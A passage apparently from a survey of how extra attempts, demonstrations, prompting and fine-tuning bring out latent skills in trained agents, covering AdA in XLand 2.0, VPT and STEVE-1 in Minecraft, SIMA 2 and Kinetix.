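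A test with text shows more clearly that a network can contain information it fails to use. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network of the kind used in language models on 4,096 codebooks, each of which turns 40 input symbols into code symbols. In some codebooks, certain entries appeared in the definition but never in an example of encoding. The trained network could recite these definitions, and it could encode messages that used those entries when the definition was in its input. Without the definition, it got almost none of them right.

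This is a latent skill in a fairly strict sense. The network has stored the entries and can apply an entry that appears in its input, but fails only because it doesn't combine the two. In principle, an assessor could get the right answer without fine-tuning by having the network write out the definition before encoding the message.

Networks don't always fail in this way. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues held back some facts about a large set of related things. The network could often work out a missing fact when similar things shared the same property, much as someone who knows that eagles are birds can guess that they have wings. It did worse when the team removed most of these hints.

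The team also tried including records of relevant past episodes in the networks' input. In the codebook test, this nearly solved the problem, but only if training had included examples of using a definition from the same document. Without such examples, accuracy was about 6%. In the mazes, agents with records reached the neglected objects significantly more often than agents without them, though still much less often than the familiar targets. These networks had also trained with the records, so the improvement doesn't cleanly measure what the original networks could do. The team made sure each network received at least one relevant record, which a practical system would have to find itself.

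## AdA: skill that shows only after several attempts

When Stooke and colleagues wiped the XLand agent's memory mid-episode, its score hardly changed. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, another DeepMind team (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) described the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which depends heavily on its memory. AdA makes several attempts at each task with its weights fixed and keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. On many tasks it does badly at first and well a few minutes later.

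### Rules the player has to discover

AdA is trained and tested in XLand 2.0, which extends the original XLand mainly by adding production rules that turn objects into other objects. Each rule has a condition, such as the yellow sphere being near the black cube, and a list of new objects, which may be empty. As soon as the condition holds, the objects in it vanish and the new ones appear. A goal can therefore involve an object that doesn't exist yet, which the player has to make.

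The designers can hide these rules from the player to varying degrees. Sometimes the player learns only that a rule exists. In other tasks one object is masked throughout the rules, or the player can see which two objects matter but not what to do with them. The player then has to experiment. The software that generates training tasks builds a chain of one to four rules leading to the goal, then adds as many as ten irrelevant objects and some dead-end rules. Triggering a dead-end rule can use up something the player needs, which makes the task impossible until the world resets.

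### Memory does the adapting

Each attempt, which Bauer and colleagues call a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets to the same starting arrangement, except that the agent may face a different way. In training, AdA attempted each task in a series of one to six trials. Its memory carried over between trials, and the team wiped it only at the end of the series.

If $o_t$ is what AdA observes at step $t$, $a_t$ its action, $r_t$ its reward and $g$ the goal, its policy has the form

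$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t, g),$$

where step 1 is the start of the first trial in the series. The 2021 agent never saw its reward, but AdA does, so it can notice that something it tried has worked. Its memory is a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and in the standard version it reaches back about 1,800 steps, or six of the longest trials.

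Training adjusts the weights to increase reward over the whole series of trials. If touching two objects in trial 1 reveals a rule that helps increase reward in trial 2, training makes that kind of experiment more likely. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the weights come to hold a method for learning new tasks. The weights don't change during a test, so any improvement between trials comes through the agent's memory.

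### Wrong Pair Disappears, trial by trial

In the hand-written task Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to hold a black cube, and there is no black cube. Two hidden rules apply to three of the objects, which we can call A, B and C. If A touches B, they turn into the black cube. If C touches B, both vanish and nothing replaces them. The world also has drops that the agent can't climb back up, and it is hard to see far. This is the run that Bauer and colleagues illustrate:

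| Trial | Experience beforehand | What AdA did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Ran into the dead end | 0 |
| 2 | 20 seconds | Made the black cube | 13 |
| 3 | 40 seconds | Made it again by a better route | 16 |

As in the original XLand, a quicker route earns more reward. An assessor who stopped after one trial would have recorded a zero. But even an ideal player could have made the same mistake, because nothing in the world shows which pair is correct.

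### The same network after one trial and after thirteen

The main test used 1,000 generated tasks whose combinations of goal and rules were absent from training. To make tasks comparable, the team divided AdA's reward by the best reward of a copy they had fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore means that AdA did roughly as well as the fine-tuned copy. They scored only the last trial of each series, so an earlier lucky success did not count unless AdA could repeat it.

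| Measure | One trial | Thirteen trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a score above 0.8 | 40% | 72% |
| Score that AdA reached on four fifths of the tasks | 0.04 | 0.61 |

With a pass mark of 0.8, the same frozen network fails about 600 tasks when tested with one trial and 280 when tested with thirteen. Thirteen trials take less than nine minutes of play, while the XLand team fine-tuned the 2021 agent for the equivalent of 154 days on each task.

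Bauer and colleagues also trained an agent in the same way except that every series had only one trial. Its first-trial scores matched AdA's. A one-trial test therefore can't tell an agent that has trained to learn from its attempts from one that hasn't. (They give only first-trial scores for this second agent, so how much it would have gained from further trials is unknown.)

Whether an agent improves over extra trials depends on its network's architecture. When the team replaced the Transformer with a plain recurrent network of the same total size, the agent failed to adapt. Adding an attention mechanism to the recurrent network, which let it look up particular moments in its past, restored most of the lost performance.

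The team also compared Transformers of 6 million to 265 million weights. The advantage of larger networks grew with the number of trials, so a one-trial test would understate what they can do. Longer memory had a similar effect, over a range of 600 to 4,200 steps. Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after about thirteen, but smaller agents trained on up to 24 trials, with four times the memory, kept improving in series lasting more than half an hour.

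For comparison, 100 people played 30 hand-written tasks after practising on 23 others. Both the people and AdA improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as fast after the team adjusted for the difference in score ranges. Comparing unadjusted scores is less reliable because the people played over a network and some reported lag.

The earlier, longer version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) mentions tasks that either people or AdA could solve, but not both. In Spacer Tool, the player must bring together two objects that are destroyed if the player touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. People solved this task but AdA didn't, and such situations are extremely rare in its training. AdA solved a version of Small Workstation with all the rules visible. People didn't, probably because it involves handling eight objects on top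 of a high plateau without knocking any off.

### Showing AdA how it is done

A demonstration can replace AdA's own exploration. In the first trial, a fine-tuned copy of AdA controlled the character while AdA's memory recorded everything from the same viewpoint. AdA then played the remaining trials itself. Although it had never seen expert play in training, its median score over the 30 tasks was higher with a demonstration than without one, whatever the number of trials. It couldn't fully match the demonstration on its first try.

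The benefit varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | What it requires | Effect of the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Up High | A short walk to a pyramid on a plateau | Helped |
| Match Colours | Finding the one useful rule out of three | Perfect score |
| Irreversible Production | Three rules in order, with the last objects close together | Optimal play |
| Find the Cube | A long, winding walk | No improvement |
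| Three Steps | Three rules | Little or none |
| Small Workstation | Five rules | Little or none |

Bauer and colleagues think the walk in Find the Cube was too long for AdA's memory. On the tasks with longer chains of rules, AdA tended to remember some of the rules and go back to experimenting for the rest. Demonstrations lowered the score on only one of the 30 tasks.

A pair of tasks called Object Permanence shows a different reason for a poor start. The player sees a yellow cube to the right and a black cube to the left, then loses sight of them and has to choose a path. The two tasks differ only in which cube is the goal, but AdA did worse in its early trials when it had to reach the yellow one. It may have picked up a habit of going left or going for black cubes. It had already seen where the yellow cube was, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. One demonstration was enough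 to correct the failure.

The team also gave AdA demonstrations by human experts on six tasks. AdA outscored the human on Hold Up High and on the yellow-cube task, but still failed Spacer Tool and a similar task, Transform to Transport, as did the fine-tuned copy. Failure after repeated attempts, an expert demonstration and fine-tuning is much better evidence of a missing skill than a zero on the first trial. It isn't conclusive, because an agent learns little from reinforcement learning if it never happens to earn a reward.

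### Missing facts and poor exploration

AdA may do better in a later trial because it has discovered facts that nobody could have known at the start. How quickly it gets there also depends on how well it explores, a skill that the first trial hardly measures. One of the hand-written tasks, 3 Spheres Jumbled, is simple enough to separate the two on paper. Picking up the right sphere out of three creates the goal object, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. The right sphere stays the same throughout the series. These are the chances of success for three imaginary players:

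| Player | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets everything | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Repeats a success, otherwise guesses | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| Also avoids spheres that have failed | 33% | 67% | 100% |

No player can beat 33% in the first trial because none has the information needed to do better. By the third trial, all three players have had the same chance to gather that information, so the differences between them are due to skill.

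AdA's scores don't allow such a clean separation. Bauer and colleagues compare AdA with a fine-tuned copy, whose weights may already hold the facts of each task. It would be fairer to compare AdA with the best possible player that starts with the same knowledge. On 3 Spheres Jumbled, that player would average only a third of the maximum score in the first trial.

The demonstrations help somewhat, because they give AdA facts it would otherwise have to find by exploring. On Match Colours, AdA normally tried various objects, but after a demonstration it triggered the right rule at once. Evidently it could already carry out the solution and just hadn't known which rule to use. Some hand-written tasks also come in two versions, one with the rules hidden and one with them visible. AdA's first-trial scores on the two versions would show how much hiding the rules lowered its performance, but the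 team doesn't analyse them this way.

AdA doesn't seem to explore more when it has more trials left. It receives the number of remaining trials as an input, but its first-trial scores were almost identical whether the series had one trial or eight. An agent with seven more trials to come might be expected to sacrifice some reward in the first to explore. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this may not increase total reward in XLand 2.0, or that training discouraged it. Training used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 300 steps away, the length of the longest trial, counts for only $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$ of its value.

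Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, point out that AdA may therefore struggle where exploring means sacrificing reward. They train one policy to explore and another to earn reward, and score the first only by how much reward the second earns afterwards. On a set of slot machines, one of which always pays a decent amount but not the best, their method earned 127.7 on average, against 56.1 for RL², the older method that AdA builds on.

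### Language models given several attempts

More recent work applies the same kind of training to language models that act as agents. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small model on series of three attempts, with written reflections in between. They compared it with models trained on separate attempts. Here are its success rates beside those of the best such model:

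| Task | Training | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | Separate attempts | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | Series of attempts | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (simulated shopping) | Separate attempts | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | Series of attempts | 67.8% | 89.1% |

A one-attempt test ranks the wrong model first if the user will allow three attempts. But these figures count a success on any attempt, so they may partly reflect more varied guessing. If each MineSweeper attempt independently had a 44.1% chance of success, 83% of three-attempt series would include a success without any learning.

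Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, avoid this problem by reporting success on the third attempt alone. They trained a model on five games and tested it, with its weights fixed, on two others. One was Mastermind, where the player has three guesses per attempt to find a three-digit code that stays the same across attempts. There are 120 possible codes and eight possible replies to a wrong guess, so three guesses can cover at most $1 + 8 + 64 = 73$ codes, and no player can win more than 61% of first attempts. By the third attempt, a perfect player would have worked out the code and always win. The model trained on series of attempts won 59% of third attempts, compared with 21% for a model trained on single attempts and 27% for the original model. Lin and colleagues also computed how an ideal player who starts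 without knowing the code would play, a comparison missing from the AdA experiments.

The ability to learn from earlier attempts can itself be latent. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) first tested language models on finding which feature of an object earns a reward. When the rules were simple, the models chose what to try almost as efficiently as an ideal player. In Alchemy, a game whose hidden rules players must work out over many trials, the models struggled to improve from one trial to the next. They did improve when prompted to summarise their observations at regular intervals, with no change to their weights.

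Further training can add to what a model learns in context. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares methods on four benchmarks and reports that learning in context gave the largest gain of any single method, and that also updating the weights raised the average further.

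## Minecraft: one trained network, fine-tuned and given instructions

In Minecraft, players dig up blocks, cut down trees and craft what they collect into tools. In 2022 OpenAI released Video PreTraining, or VPT, a network that had learned the game by imitating people. OpenAI also fine-tuned it with rewards until it could sometimes make one of the game's hardest tools. A year later, researchers in Toronto trained it to follow short instructions. Both projects started from the same family of networks, so they show which skills two kinds of elicitation can bring out of similar weights.

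### Learning from 70,000 hours of video

VPT plays with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does, and chooses an action 20 times a second, which makes learning from rewards alone almost hopeless. Breaking one log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that attacked at random half the time would do that about once in $2^{60}$ (roughly a billion billion) tries.

There are plenty of Minecraft videos online, but they show the screen and not the keys. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their keystrokes. With 1,962 hours of these recordings, they trained a helper network to work out which keys a player had pressed. This is easier than playing, because the helper can also look at the frames that come afterwards. The team ran the helper on 70,000 hours of online video and then trained VPT to predict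 each action from the frames up to that moment, by minimising

$$\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action the helper inferred, and $\theta$ stands for VPT's weights. There is no reward in this training and no goal. VPT simply does what a player in the videos would probably do next.

A zero-shot test of VPT therefore means leaving it in a new world for an hour and counting what it collects. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks and occasionally made a crafting table, the bench needed to make most tools. It averaged 0.19 tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also swam, hunted, picked flowers and took things from village chests, but it never made a tool.

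These zero-shot results poorly predicted how well the models would do after further training. Baker and colleagues trained VPT in three sizes, and the smallest did best zero-shot, even making some wooden tools. After all three were fine-tuned on recordings of contractors building houses, the order reversed and the largest did best. The largest model's zero-shot play also stopped improving a third of the way through its original training, but the longer it had trained, the better it did after fine-tuning. The team suspects that the larger networks had adapted too closely to the look of online video, and that a little training on recordings from the game itself could correct this.

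Training on the house-building recordings took about six hours on 16 processors. Afterwards, the largest model made wooden and stone tools, and 213 times as many crafting tables as before. It made about 40 tables an hour, seven times the contractors' rate and far more than anyone needs, so the count probably reflects a new habit more than greater ability. The tools are better evidence of skill. A fresh network trained on the same recordings did far worse, so much of the improvement depended on what VPT had already learned.

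*Odysseus* (2026) describes a similar case in a Mario game. Supervised training alone did not observably improve a vision-language model, but the model then got further with reinforcement learning than the original model did. A test between the two stages would have missed the benefit of the supervised training.

### Ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe

For their main fine-tuning experiment, Baker and colleagues chose the diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make. They gave the agent ten. The player has to make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron, and an iron one to mine diamonds. The iron also needs smelting in a furnace. Rewarding only the final pickaxe would have given the agent almost nothing to learn from, so the team rewarded every item on the way:

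| Items | Reward for the full quantity of each |
|---|---|
| Logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 |
| Coal, torches | 2 |
| Iron ore, iron ingots, iron pickaxe | 4 |
| Diamonds (three) | 8 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 |

For example, each log earned an eighth of a point, up to eight logs. Only diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no limit.

Fine-tuning the middle-sized VPT took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. The agent played roughly 1.4 million episodes, or 233,000 hours. That is more than three times the running time of the videos, though VPT had trained on those 15 times. Fine-tuning was therefore a much larger share of the agent's total training than in XLand, where it was 0.05%.

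The team compared four runs:

| Starting network | Penalty for departing from earlier behaviour | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | A few sticks |
| VPT | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces |
| VPT, after extra training on early-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxe |
| VPT, after extra training on early-game videos | No | Crafting table |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The figures for human players with the same aim were 57%, 15% and 12%.

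The from-scratch control received almost no reward, much like the XLand controls that scored zero on most tasks. It never learned to collect logs reliably, so it could not practise any later step. This shows that the agent needed VPT's training to get started, but not whether VPT could already smelt iron or mine diamonds.

VPT's training videos included people smelting, yet VPT never did it when tested. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may have had a latent ability to smelt once it had the ore and the furnace. In the second run in the table, the agent collected ore and built furnaces but never learned to smelt, probably because VPT was so unlikely to try it that the agent hardly ever earned the reward.

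The third run succeeded after extra training on videos of the first few minutes of play. These videos were a subset of those VPT had already learned from, so they contained no new examples. They made the early steps more habitual, and reinforcement learning then got all the way to the diamond pickaxe. An assessor with six days and 80 graphics processors who tried only the second run could have concluded that smelting was beyond the network. (The team did each run only once, so luck may explain part of the difference.)

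Giving an agent the materials is a much easier way to look for a skill like this. Baker and colleagues did so with a version of VPT they had fine-tuned on captioned videos, again from the original collection. They opened the crafting window, supplied various resources and asked for a particular item. The agent tended to ignore the request and make what players usually make next. When asked for a wooden pickaxe, it often made a stone one if it had the materials. VPT never got as far as a stone pickaxe in an ordinary zero-shot test, so the crafting step can't have been what stopped it. The team doesn't report a similar test with ore, fuel and a furnace.

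### The penalty for changing too much

While an agent is learning to collect logs, it earns nothing for knowing how to smelt. Changes to the weights that help with logs can therefore damage the smelting skill before it has ever been useful. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. To prevent it, the team added a penalty to the training,

$$L = \rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)},$$

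where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy in training, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is a standard measure of how far two policies differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the old policy would choose equally between two actions. If the new one chooses them 60% and 40% of the time, the sum is 0.02. If it chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the sum is 0.51. Small adjustments cost little, and nearly abandoning an old habit costs a lot.

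The strength $\rho$ started at 0.2 and fell by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending near 0.03. The agent therefore had to stay close to its old behaviour early on but could depart from it later.

Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. The agent collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already get before the rewards began. Baker and colleagues conclude that it had forgotten the later skills while it practised collecting these items.

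Forgetting is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The penalty also guides exploration, because it pushes the agent to do what a human player might do when the rewards don't favor any action. The run without the penalty also used a learning rate about seven times lower, which was the best of five the team tried. At the normal rate, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. The agent may therefore have kept its later skills but never got far enough to use them. Giving it the materials for a wooden pickaxe would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

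In *ADEPT* (2026), a recent parallel from robotics, ordinary reinforcement learning drove a trained robot hand's success to zero within a few updates. A more careful method, which included imitating the old policy, improved the hand's success. The learning rate seems to have mattered most, since every version with the higher rate collapsed, even with the other protections. Simulated humanoids can also lose skills during fine-tuning. A drop in score after fine-tuning may therefore be due more to the training method than to the agent.

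### STEVE-1: adding a goal

VPT has no input for a goal, so it can't be given instructions. Baker and colleagues' caption-trained version responded to instructions, but only weakly. It collected more wood, seeds or dirt when instructed to, while instructions to gather flowers or hunt had no clear effect, although VPT does both unprompted.

In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) had more success by relabelling past play with the outcomes it reached. They used MineCLIP, an existing network that turns a 16-frame clip or a sentence into a list of numbers and produces similar lists for clips and sentences that match. They picked a random moment up to ten seconds ahead in a recording of play, took MineCLIP's numbers for the clip ending there, and attached them as a goal to all the steps leading up to it. If a player wandered over to a tree and broke a log, the recording became an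 example of how to break a log, whatever the player had intended. The researchers then trained VPT to predict the player's actions from both the frames and the attached goal.

To let people type their goals, the team trained a small model to convert the numbers MineCLIP produces for a sentence into those it produces for a matching clip. They labelled only 2,000 clips by hand, less than half an hour of play in total. All the training cost $60 in rented computing, adding about 1% to what had gone into training VPT.

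This step changes VPT's weights, so it is more than goal re-specification. It adds a goal input and links it to behaviour. A user can only re-specify a goal with fixed weights after this step.

As a control, a network with random weights was trained on the same recordings. It learned to collect dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees, while networks that started from VPT could do both. The recordings were evidently enough to teach digging, but chopping trees depended on earlier training. The best starting point was a VPT model already trained with reinforcement learning, so some of STEVE-1's abilities may come from the rewards and not from the original videos.

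The team tested STEVE-1 on 11 short tasks: digging, getting dirt, looking at the sky, breaking leaves, chopping a tree, collecting seeds, breaking a flower, exploring, swimming, going underwater and opening the inventory. They added two tasks with two steps each, building a tower and making planks. By their count it reliably completed 12 of the 13. On four measures they compared it with a VPT model that had no goal input and with the caption-trained version:

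| Measure | Compared with VPT without a goal | Compared with caption-trained VPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 times as much | 3.3 times |
| Seeds collected | 22 times as many | 8.1 times |
| Wood collected | 4.9 times as much | 4.4 times |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 times as far | 2.2 times |

VPT without a goal has no particular tendency to collect dirt, so the 75 doesn't mean that STEVE-1 is 75 times better at digging. The second column is a better comparison because both agents had received the request. It probably understates the difference, since the caption-trained version had five minutes per episode and STEVE-1 had two and a half.

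### More from STEVE-1 with its weights fixed

Once STEVE-1 could be given goals, Lifshitz and colleagues greatly improved its results without further training by rewording the request. Asked to "get dirt", it collected 9.2 blocks on average. With a longer request that repeated the idea in several ways, including "dig hole" and "gather a ton of dirt", it collected 26.7.

Splitting a task into steps helped even more. When the team asked directly for a tower or for planks, STEVE-1 almost never succeeded. When they had it collect dirt before asking for the tower, it succeeded half the time, and when they had it collect wood before asking for planks, it succeeded 70% of the time. It could do each step, but it didn't gather the materials first when given only the final goal.

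Another gain came from changing how the network's outputs turned into actions. STEVE-1 can score every possible action with the goal, $f_{\text{goal}}$, and without it, $f_{\text{none}}$. The agent then acts on the combined score

$$(1+\lambda)\,f_{\text{goal}} - \lambda\, f_{\text{none}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ amplifies the goal's effect on the agent's behaviour. At zero, the agent often behaved as VPT usually does. At the best settings, between about 5 and 7, it collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as at zero, so testing only at zero would have missed most of what the same weights could do.

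### What each method brought out

Reinforcement learning produced an agent that uses a long chain of skills to reach one fixed goal and can't take requests for anything else. STEVE-1 responds to many requests, but mostly ones it can finish within seconds. Lifshitz and colleagues report that it can't obtain a diamond or build a house, and that it struggles to make complicated items such as a boat or a bookcase. One likely reason is that its training goals lay at most ten seconds ahead. Raising that limit made its performance worse.

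Whether an agent uses a skill on request can depend heavily on the method. VPT picked flowers without being asked, but captions failed to make it do so on request. STEVE-1 broke flowers most often when given that goal. The captions clearly failed to connect the request to a skill VPT already had.

It is harder to tell whether these agents have the skills to build a house. Neither project produced an agent that builds one on request, although STEVE-1's training recordings included many hours of contractors doing so. Asking the caption-trained VPT for a house made no visible difference to its behavior. But nobody rewarded either agent for building a house, and the chained requests show that STEVE-1 can easily fail a task even when it can perform the steps. The agents may lack the skill, or they may need better planning to use the skills they have.

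Other models can supply the planning. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Optimus-1, which plans its own steps and passes them to STEVE-1 to carry out. It also reports that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, after about 27 hours. Those agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their players instead of using a mouse and keyboard, so we can't infer much from their success about the motor skills that VPT had to learn.

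### Newer agents in unfamiliar games

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) extended VPT's approach to more than 1,000 games. They collected 40,000 hours of video in which an overlay shows the player's controller, and trained a network to imitate the player's inputs. To test transfer, they left one game out of training, fine-tuned the network on that game, and trained an identical network from scratch with the same data and computing budget.

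This control did much better than those in XLand and VPT. Fine-tuned NitroGen's relative advantage over it averaged 10% in one held-out game and 25% in another. In the second game, with 30 hours of training data, the advantage was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for game-specific tasks. Prior training apparently gave NitroGen general gaming skills, but both networks had to learn the game-specific tasks largely from the new data. Magne and colleagues don't give NitroGen's zero-shot score on the held-out games, so the elicitation gap is unknown.

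In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) started from Gemini, a model trained mainly on text and images. Without training on gameplay, two versions of Gemini completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks across ten game environments, despite extensive prompt work. After fine-tuning on human play and then training with rewards, the resulting agent, SIMA 2, came close to human performance in those environments. The gap is large, but fine-tuning also taught the model a great deal about how to use the controls, and the team reports no comparison with a model trained from scratch.

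SIMA 2 was also tested on ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never trained on. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. It then practised in the game without human demonstrations, while Gemini scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 eventually passed the success mark of 50 on every task.

Gemini's scores were both the training signal and the final measure, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly rather than how to do the tasks better. Two other results suggest that its skills did improve. When people guided it through the game, the practised agent got further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. In a separate experiment, practice in computer-generated city scenes improved its scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised.

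Luo and colleagues report that another agent, Gamer, also improved on tasks it hadn't practised. On two quests that its developers kept out of training, its success at reaching milestones rose from 34.4% to 80.0% and from 47.9% to 83.6% after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Because the game itself was familiar, these gains don't show how Gamer would do in an unfamiliar one.

Even the first score in an unfamiliar game depends on which attempts the testers count. For unseen browser games, *Game-TARS* (2025) reports the best of at least five runs, so its scores already include some elicitation. In its tests with people, the SIMA Team counted only the first attempts of experienced gamers who were new to ASKA. These players succeeded on about 32% of a sample of tasks, and the team notes that players can learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks.

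## Kinetix: fine-tuning agents trained on random physics tasks

XLand's source code isn't public, so outside researchers can't repeat its fine-tuning experiment. In October 2024, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues at the University of Oxford published *Kinetix*, which describes a similar experiment in a simpler world, and released the code and trained agents. As in XLand, a general agent usually learned a hard new task much faster than a fresh network did. On one task, the general agent succeeded in about one attempt in 20 before any fine-tuning.

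### One rule for every level

Each Kinetix level is a two-dimensional physics puzzle in a square box. It contains circles and polygons, joints that connect them (some with motors), and thrusters that push them. The agent controls every motor and thruster. Its goal is for the green shape to touch the blue one without touching anything red. The agent gains 1 point for success and loses 1 point if the green shape touches red, and either ends the episode.

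This rule covers very different problems, including a pinball table, a lunar lander, a catapult, cars and walking robots. The Kinetix agent may have to work out how to move a new body in every level, whereas the XLand agent always had the same one.

The agent receives the position, speed, mass and friction of every shape and the power of every motor. Kinetix has no hidden rules and no co-players with secret goals. An agent could fail on XLand's Make Follow Easy or in AdA's first trials because it lacked facts it couldn't have known. Kinetix rules out that explanation, so a low first score is easier to interpret.

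### Training on levels of middling difficulty

A generator builds random levels by adding shapes one at a time, either loose or attached to an existing shape. Every level has one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. The generator rejects levels that get solved when the agent does nothing, but it has no way to check whether a level can be solved at all.

The team therefore let the agent's own results decide what it practised. At regular intervals they ran the current agent on 12,288 new levels and kept the 1,024 with the highest learnability,

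$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The method drops impossible levels without having to identify them, but it also drops possible levels that the agent has never solved. Agents that trained on unselected levels did worse. On large levels, they did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random.

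Each agent trained for 5 billion steps, one-fortieth as many as the final XLand agent. At the speeds the team reports, this takes about 35 hours on one graphics processor for small levels and 70 hours for large ones.

### Zero-shot results by size

The team tested the agents on 74 levels that they had designed by hand and kept out of training. The generator could in principle have produced any of them. For each size, they trained an agent on random levels of that size and tested it on the hand-made ones:

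| Size | Most polygons, besides the box | Most circles | Most joints | Zero-shot result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 | 1 | Solved most levels |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 2 | Solved some levels |
| Large | 8 | 4 | 6 | Improved slowly and unevenly during training |

Matthews and colleagues think the large levels are harder partly because more of the random ones are impossible, which leaves the agent with less useful practice.

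A separate experiment shows some skill that the solve rate would miss. The team put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the level, so no agent could succeed, and measured whether the agent moved its body underneath the shape. The general agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, and somewhat less well with a snake. With randomly generated bodies, its position still followed the shape's, but more loosely. An agent acting at random did not follow the shape.

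### Fine-tuning on the large levels

In its main fine-tuning experiment, Kinetix started with the agent trained on medium levels and trained a separate copy on each large hand-made level. As a control, it trained a new network from scratch on each level. Every run was repeated with five random seeds. Across the whole set of large levels, the fine-tuned agents did better than the networks trained from scratch.

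Fine-tuning helped most clearly on hard versions of two standard robot tests, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The general agent couldn't solve either one zero-shot, but after fine-tuning it completed both competently. The networks trained from scratch couldn't do so consistently.

This doesn't show that the general agent had already learned to hop and walk. Medium levels have at most two joints, so it had never had to coordinate a body with more. It probably learned some of that coordination during fine-tuning, using what it had already learned about motors, weight and balance. The training reward made this easier because it gave the agent a little credit for any progress towards the blue shape. A walker that staggers half a metre before falling scores higher than one that falls at once, so the agent can improve long before it first succeeds.

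On the level Thruster-Large-Obstacles, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than the fresh network. Matthews and colleagues don't explain why. The agent may have learned a habit from random levels that doesn't work there, such as heading straight for the blue shape, and had to unlearn it first. The rats that had learned the wrong place for the hidden platform had a similar problem.

Fine-tuning may also have weakened some of the agent's other skills. In a single run, an agent trained on small levels, then medium ones, then small ones again, and its scores on medium levels fell in the last stage.

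### Car-Ramp

In Car-Ramp, a car has to jump a gap to reach its target. It starts too close to the ramp to build up enough speed, so it must first back away from the target. The reward for progress makes this hard to discover. At each step, it is

$$R^d_t = \kappa\,(d_t - d_{t+1}),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the green and blue shapes at time $t$ and $\kappa$ is a constant that keeps the reward small. Backing away makes it negative. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, leaving out discounting, these rewards add up to

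$$\kappa\,(d_0 - d_T),$$

so only the starting and final distances matter. A car that drives straight to the edge of the gap collects everything available on the near side. A car that backs up first loses some reward, earns it back on the way forward and ends up no better off unless it clears the gap. With discounting it ends up slightly worse off, because the loss comes first. Until a network has made the jump at least once, it has no reason to back up.

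A general agent trained on large levels solved Car-Ramp, a level it had never seen, in about 5% of attempts. After a small amount of fine-tuning, it solved the level reliably. Networks trained from scratch on Car-Ramp never reached the target in a billion steps.

The control also helps rule out luck as an explanation for the 5%. A fresh network acts almost randomly at first, so if random driving cleared the gap close to one time in 20, the control would have reached the target almost immediately. The general agent must have learned something from other levels that made the jump far more likely.

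It is less clear what the agent had learned before fine-tuning. It may have had some grasp of run-ups, or just a habit of rocking back and forth that occasionally gave it enough speed. Fine-tuning could make either one reliable. The physics is deterministic and the level always starts the same way, so the fine-tuned agent could even have memorised a sequence of motor commands. Moving the ramp or widening the gap slightly would show whether it can adjust its run-up, but Matthews and colleagues report no such test.

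### Why one success in twenty matters

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

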